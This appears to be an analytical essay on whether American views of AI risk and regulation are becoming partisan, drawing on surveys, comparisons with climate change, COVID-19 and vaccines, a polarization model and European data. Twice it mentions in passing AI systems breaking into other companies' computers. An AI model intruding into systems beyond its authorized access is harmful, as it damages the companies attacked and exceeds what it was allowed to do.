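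All 24 estimated effects, covering three messengers, four policies and two parties, pointed toward tougher policy, including the effects of Trump's warning on Democrats and Biden's on Republicans. The only clear difference between the parties' responses was on limiting scientific exchange, where Biden's warning brought Democrats closer to Republicans. Trump's warning may have widened the partisan gap on military spending by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but that could be chance.

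A similar experiment in 2019 had suggested that Trump's warnings pushed the parties apart. The researchers think their results differed because both parties had since come to agree about China. People of either party in their control group, who had read no warning, saw China as more of a threat than the 2019 control group had. If the researchers are right, a party leader's name matters less once both parties accept his claim.

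For AI, this suggests that the China argument could lower support for a slowdown in both parties without changing the gap between them. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the experiment didn't ask participants to give up something they wanted, such as safer AI, to stay ahead. Second, all three messengers made the same claim, so participants didn't have to choose between them. In the AI dispute, both sides accept that China is a rival but disagree about whether to race it or negotiate with it, and the parties already differed on international cooperation.

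### Comparing the issues with AI

The table compares AI with these four issues and climate change. A positive gap means Democrats were more worried or more supportive of protection. The questions differ from row to row, so only the direction and rough size of each change are comparable.

| Issue | Gap at the start | After about 5 years | After about 10 years | Party leaders on opposite sides? | Costs mainly on one party's supporters? | Direct experience? |
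|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (effects have begun) | −1 (1997) | +20 (2001)* | +35 (2008) | Yes | Partly, in coal and oil regions | Little at first |
| COVID-19 (wearing a mask) | +17 (spring 2020) | No figure, but at least +42 by August 2021 | Too soon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vaccines (MMR for school) | +4 (2016) | About +28 (2023) | +34 (2025) | Not clearly at first | No | Of vaccines, but rarely of measles |
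| Genetically modified food (worse for health) | No matching figure | No matching figure | +1 (2016, after 22 years) | No | No | Yes, mostly without noticing |
| China (seen as a threat) | No matching figure; Republicans favored tougher policies | Worry up in both parties (2019–2023) | Too soon | No | No | Little |
| AI (more concerned than excited) | −14 (2021) | +1 (2025) | Too soon | On some questions | Not so far | Of chatbots, but not of catastrophe |

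The asterisk marks a different question, on whether human pollution is the main cause of warming.

Partisan gaps most closely match disagreement between party leaders. Party supporters split over climate change and COVID-19, where their leaders disagreed, but not over genetically modified food, where their leaders didn't. Vaccines fit this pattern less well because the partisan gap began to open without clear disagreement between leaders.

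The cost column is less helpful for explaining which issues divided by party. Emissions limits threatened jobs in coal and oil regions, many of which vote Republican, and that may have hardened the climate divide. But masks cost almost nothing, and they divided people more than isolation did. Direct experience of a problem doesn't seem to prevent a partisan divide, since COVID-19 killed people in every state and the parties still disagreed about it. Americans may therefore not unite over AI even after they have had more experience of it.

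It would be easy to read a rule into this table. Suppose we count climate change, COVID-19 and vaccines as divided and the other two past issues as undivided. There are ten ways to pick three issues out of five, so a trait that three of them happen to share would match the divided ones by luck one time in ten. Anyone who tries ten unrelated traits has about a 65% chance of finding at least one perfect match:

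1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The cases are also not a random sample. People study climate change and COVID-19 because they divided the country, while issues that never became controversial are left out. The five cases aren't independent either, since COVID-19 seems to have changed opinion about vaccines. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because leaders may take opposite sides on issues where they see their voters already starting to disagree.

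AI also differs from all five issues in ways that limit the comparison. The strangest difference is that some of AI's makers warn against it, whereas oil companies played down global warming and seed companies insisted that their crops were safe. When Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown, Jensen Huang agreed with Trump in opposing it. A Republican who normally sides with business against regulation could therefore find businesses to support on either side, and a Democrat who distrusts large companies could find companies to distrust on either side.

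Scientists also disagree more about AI catastrophe than they did about any of the scientific questions in the table. A Republican leader who denied that people were warming the planet was rejecting an expert consensus, but a politician who calls human extinction from AI far-fetched can quote eminent computer scientists who agree.

Finally, AI itself keeps changing, whereas carbon dioxide affected the climate in the same way in 2008 as in 1997. When Pew first asked about AI in 2021, it gave recognizing speech as an example. Five years later, AI systems were breaking into other companies' computers. Some of the movement in AI polls may be due more to changes in the technology people are asked about than to politicians.

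## What pushes AI toward a party divide and what holds it back

Voters also influence politicians. A senator considering a 2028 presidential run will look at what people already believe about AI before saying much about it, and has little reason to raise the subject if it would split the party's supporters.

### Beliefs that a politician could use

In a November 2023 YouGov survey reported in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI. The questions covered prices, product quality, wages, hiring, and whether AI would help workers or replace them. The researchers then used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers instead of by age or income.

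Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes the four groups they found:

- Complementers think AI will make workers better at their jobs.
- Substituters think AI will replace workers.
- Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects people promise.
- Uncertains don't know what to expect.

The study's abstract says a "significant" share of people see AI as a threat but gives no figure. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes the Skeptics differently, as people without decisive views. If that description is more accurate, party leaders could probably sway the Skeptics as easily as they could sway the Uncertains.

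Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred to help people adapt, for example through retraining or wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. Democrats usually favor automation taxes more than Republicans do, while Republicans are usually more supportive of immigration limits, so a politician from either party could appeal to Substituters by stressing the policy that party prefers.

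People's beliefs about AI also predicted how they voted, and Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divided voters along party lines. They expect politicians to take advantage of this because, as Dolan (2026) explains in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, people who think a technology is unfairly hurting some group tend to support politicians who promise to stop it. The parties can also extend their existing positions on unions, free markets and business regulation to AI.

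The survey is good evidence that politicians could draw on existing attitudes to divide the parties over AI, but not that they would succeed. It also can't show whether people chose a party because of their beliefs about AI or adopted those beliefs because of their party. The survey dates from late 2023, before the parties switched places on general concern about AI, so the links between these beliefs and party may have changed too.

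Magistro plans to find out by surveying 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. Waves of that size could detect a large shift in the partisan gap after a leader took a position, but would probably miss a shift of a few points.

There is better evidence that beliefs about AI and jobs have political effects. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* reports a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, who tended to think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Those who held this belief were less satisfied with democracy. Experiments with about 1,200 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States suggest that the belief contributes to the dissatisfaction. But people who lose faith in democracy may stop voting rather than switch parties.

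Politicians may also fail to notice what voters fear. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected AI to help workers and favored long-term policies. Their constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers, and wanted protection from short-term harm. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the makeup of the two groups. A politician who expects AI to help workers is unlikely to campaign against it until a rival shows that doing so wins votes.

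### A model in which leaders gain from a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) suggests a more cynical motive, using a mathematical model in which a leader can benefit from keeping the public divided, whatever the issue. AI's role in the model is to make persuasion cheaper.

The leader chooses between two policies and needs the support of at least half the public to enact either one. He can pay to change people's minds, but he doesn't know which policy he will want in the future. The model's main assumption about persuasion is that its cost rises faster than the number of people persuaded, so moving opinion by 10 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 5.

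Suppose 65% of the public supports strict rules for AI companies, and the leader supports them too. There is an even chance that next term he will want to scrap the rules, and he would then have to bring support down to 50%. Let the cost of moving opinion be the square of the number of points moved, and assume that getting his way is worth the cost. He can wait, or he can give up 5 points of support now:

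expected cost of waiting = 0.5 × 15² = 112.5

expected cost of moving 5 points now = 5² + 0.5 × 10² = 75

A leader can do better by weakening support for his own policy, because a nearly even split is easy to tip either way. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull" and proves that a single leader never gains by moving opinion away from 50%. The pull gets stronger as persuasion gets easier.

The example depends on the assumption about costs. If every point cost the same, waiting would cost 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and moving early would cost 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so he would wait.

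The result also changes when two leaders with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly split public is easy for the opponent to win over too, so each leader has a reason to build up support that the other would find too hard to reverse. Easier persuasion can make the public more or less divided, depending on the starting point. The model therefore makes no firm prediction for the United States, where two parties alternate in power.

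Kunievsky's model also measures polarization by how evenly the whole public is split, rather than by the gap between the parties. If half of Democrats and half of Republicans supported strict AI rules, polarization would be at its maximum even though the partisan gap was zero. It would be just as high if the parties were the same size and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans supported the rules.

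Trump's campaign against a slowdown can't test the model, because any theory predicts that a leader will try to reduce support for a policy he opposes. The single-leader version's distinctive prediction is that leaders who already have majority support, such as Democrats who favor AI regulation, will let it slip if they think they might change their minds. Testing this would take repeated polls, records of each side's spending on persuasion, and some measure of how likely leaders were to switch positions. The two-leader version predicts that a party expecting to lose power will sometimes try to push support far beyond a bare majority. It is hard to think of a politician who has knowingly campaigned to make his own policy less popular, so the single-leader prediction seems the less likely of the two to hold up.

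AI might reduce political polarization. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, argues that chatbots give everyone similar, middle-of-the-road answers, much as a few television networks once did. He cites research in which people who discussed politics with a chatbot became more moderate. However, ChatGPT changed fewer minds about economics when researchers warned people that it was biased toward the other party. If Republicans come to see chatbots as left-wing, chatbots will probably have less of a moderating effect on them.

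### What the parties have to gain before 2028

In September, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* that neither party was willing to use voters' mistrust of AI companies in the midterm elections. Six weeks later, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats with presidential ambitions were starting to use that mistrust.

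Mentions of technology by 21 possible Democratic candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, nearly quadrupled in social media posts and nearly tripled in press releases between January 1 and mid-October, according to an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts and 3,868 press releases. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the press releases.

That is a large increase, but the analysis counted mentions of technology in general, and the press releases focused on data centers and banning phones in schools. It therefore doesn't show that Democrats talked more about loss of human control. The analysis was also done for Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation and benefits if politicians think the subject wins votes. Without the same count for Republicans, we can't tell whether Democrats were unusual.

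Democrats still have a clear incentive to criticize the AI industry. In October, Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reported a poll in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The president is closely identified with the industry, so Democrats can criticize him and the industry together. According to Mills and Curi, likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to AI. But the Democrats' lead in AP-NORC's September poll was only 2 points, so AI is more of an opportunity for them than an advantage.

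Republican politicians are in a harder position, because many of their voters want more regulation than Trump does. When Toscano and Stone asked voters to choose one word or phrase for AI, 36% picked "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Few voters share Trump's enthusiasm, but a Republican who criticizes it risks a quarrel with the politician whose endorsement Republican voters value most. Ron DeSantis has criticized it despite that risk, while others have distanced themselves from Trump less.

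The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so another Republican will lead the party into the 2028 election. A nominee who thinks like Josh Hawley could give Republican voters the opposite cue from the one they get now. For a party divide to last, either the next Republican leader would have to keep Trump's position, or Democrats would have to associate themselves so closely with AI safety that Republicans rejected it anyway. The second could happen even if no Republican campaigned for it, since naming Bernie Sanders was enough to lower Republican support for his AI bill.

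All of these incentives grow if more people base their votes on AI. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, but concedes that it did not appear in Gallup's latest list of voters' most important issues. His prediction depends on AI disrupting people's lives much sooner than most of them expect. If it does, politicians will struggle to avoid taking a side.

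Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. About two-thirds of Americans in the October poll opposed building new ones in the United States, and even more opposed having one in their own community. City Journal counts dozens of local moratoria and reports that community opposition has blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars in projects. Legislators in both Democratic and Republican states have proposed bans.

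This shared opposition to data centers probably slows a party divide, because it gives Republicans a reason to disagree with Trump on a local issue. But people who oppose a data center may not be worried about AI risk. A farmer worried about water and electricity prices may not object to training the same model 500 miles away. Opposition to data centers could also become a Democratic cause. By late October, New York was the only state to have passed a moratorium, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for a national one. If Democrats become the main advocates in Washington, Republicans may start to see it as a Democratic position, as many seem to have done with climate change.

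### What should AI safety advocates do?

People who want stronger protection against catastrophic AI risk disagree about how to handle the pressure toward a party divide. Some want to keep their cause separate from all others, some would accept help from whichever party offers it, and some would prefer to attract less attention.

The case for keeping AI safety separate from other causes is that linking them also attracts those causes' opponents. In Illinois, a measure on AI in hiring had support from both parties but lost some Republican votes when legislators added reporting on race. A campaign that treats AI safety as part of the fight against climate change or billionaires may gain activists on the left but lose conservatives who would otherwise have agreed with it about AI.

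The best objection is that hardly anyone votes on AI safety alone. The extinction message was also the least persuasive in the October 2025 message test, so a campaign that talks only about catastrophe leaves out more persuasive arguments. The evidence suggests being selective about which causes to join. In Annenberg's summer survey, the parties were much further apart on AI's harm to the environment than on children's online safety. Joining a campaign to protect children from chatbots therefore seems much less likely to divide the parties than joining one about carbon emissions.

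Those who would accept partisan allies argue that a party with a majority can pass laws, and that AI could advance too quickly to wait for both parties to agree. The main objection is that the other party can weaken those laws when it gains power. Both happened with climate policy. Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut back many of its tax credits in 2025 with no Democratic support.

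AI safety advocates could find it even harder to pass a law with one party's votes. Both of those laws went through a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and rules on testing AI models probably wouldn't qualify for the budget procedure. A safety law would then need support from both parties unless one had 60 senators or abolished the filibuster. Allies in one party are more useful in states where that party controls the government, although a law passed that way could still make AI safety look partisan elsewhere.

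The third group prefers to work quietly with officials. Its members can cite the AI laws that states passed with bipartisan support while few voters were paying attention, and genetically modified food, which never became a partisan issue.

Safety advocates can't keep the subject quiet by themselves, because company leaders, the president and AI systems that break into other companies' computers all make news. Their opponents are also looking for public support, and City Journal's article calls for "a new, pro-AI majority". If safety advocates stop talking to voters, their opponents will do more of the explaining. Silence can also leave a party open to misinformation, as may have happened with Republicans and vaccines. Working quietly may still suit a technical bill that nobody else is fighting over, but after September 2026 it no longer looks realistic for deciding whether to slow AI down.

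Many advocates combine these approaches by seeking well-known allies in both parties, such as Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The evidence for this is more encouraging than for the other options. In the seven-country experiment on COVID-19, people supported policies more when leaders of rival parties proposed them together. But nobody has tested this for AI, and a Republican senator's support may do little to persuade Republican voters if Trump opposes the same bill.

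### Is the pattern American?

Evidence from other countries suggests that support for AI regulation isn't inevitably a left-wing or right-wing position. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

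People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People preferred safety in all seven countries, although the result for China could be due to chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

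Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no clear difference to these choices. How risky and unpredictable they thought AI was mattered more. The result fits the idea that people judge AI without much help from ideology when nobody tells them which side supports what. But ideology is a rough substitute for party, and combining seven countries can hide what happens in one. Americans were 14% of the sample. If left and right differed by 10 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the difference in the whole sample would be about

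0.14 × 10 = 1.4 points

A gap that small would be easy to miss. The proposals also had no named supporters, so the experiment did not test how people would react to a party cue.

The United States and Britain do stand out in a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate, described in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026). Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% of people in the seven continental countries. Among progressive voters in the United States and Britain, the share was as high as 57%, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers.

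Dessewffy concludes that hostility to AI on the left is an "Anglo-American" product and urges Europe's progressives not to adopt it. He gives no matching figures for conservatives, so we can't calculate how far apart left and right were in any country. The difference between continents may also have little to do with politicians. He points out that Europe has seen fewer job losses attributed to AI and that Europeans are much less opposed to living near a data center. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people were neutral or didn't know what they thought, so party leaders could still influence many people if they start to argue about AI.

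Parties have already started discussing AI in parliament. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used language models to analyze what parties said about AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026.

| Party family | Main view of AI at work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats | Opportunity | Encourage adoption and investment |
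| Radical right | Opportunity | Encourage adoption and investment |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Lean toward adoption |
| Greens | Lean toward threat | Split between adoption and regulation |
| Radical left | Threat | Regulate and restrict |

So politicians outside the United States also divide between a right that promotes AI and a left that wants to restrain it, at least when they talk about work. Across all parties, however, politicians proposed encouraging AI more often than regulating or restricting it (55% of proposed responses versus 22%). AI and work still took up less than 1% of speeches in 2026, so most voters in these countries have probably heard little of the disagreement. The speeches also don't show how parties see catastrophic risk.

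Radical-right leaders have mostly not attacked AI, although they have an audience for such attacks. This is surprising because earlier research linked the threat of automation to support for their parties. Trump's Republicans are in a similar position, with voters more worried about AI than he is. These parties may care more about beating foreign competitors than about their own supporters' fears.

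Chueri and Törnberg also found that, after accounting for party family and country, governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity, while opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. If the same pattern applies to the United States, some of the Democrats' current criticism comes from being out of power and could fade under a Democratic president.

Britain could soon provide a useful comparison with the United States. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported on December 4 that the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. In October, Freedman (2026) had published an analysis by the polling company Focaldata titled *AI as the next political divide*. Burnham's cue is the opposite of Trump's and comes from a head of government on the left. If Labour voters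 become more worried and supporters of the parties to its right become less worried, that would be evidence that party leaders can divide the public over AI outside the United States as well. If both groups become more worried, voters may have treated the warning as ordinary news, or the opposition parties may not have disagreed with it yet.
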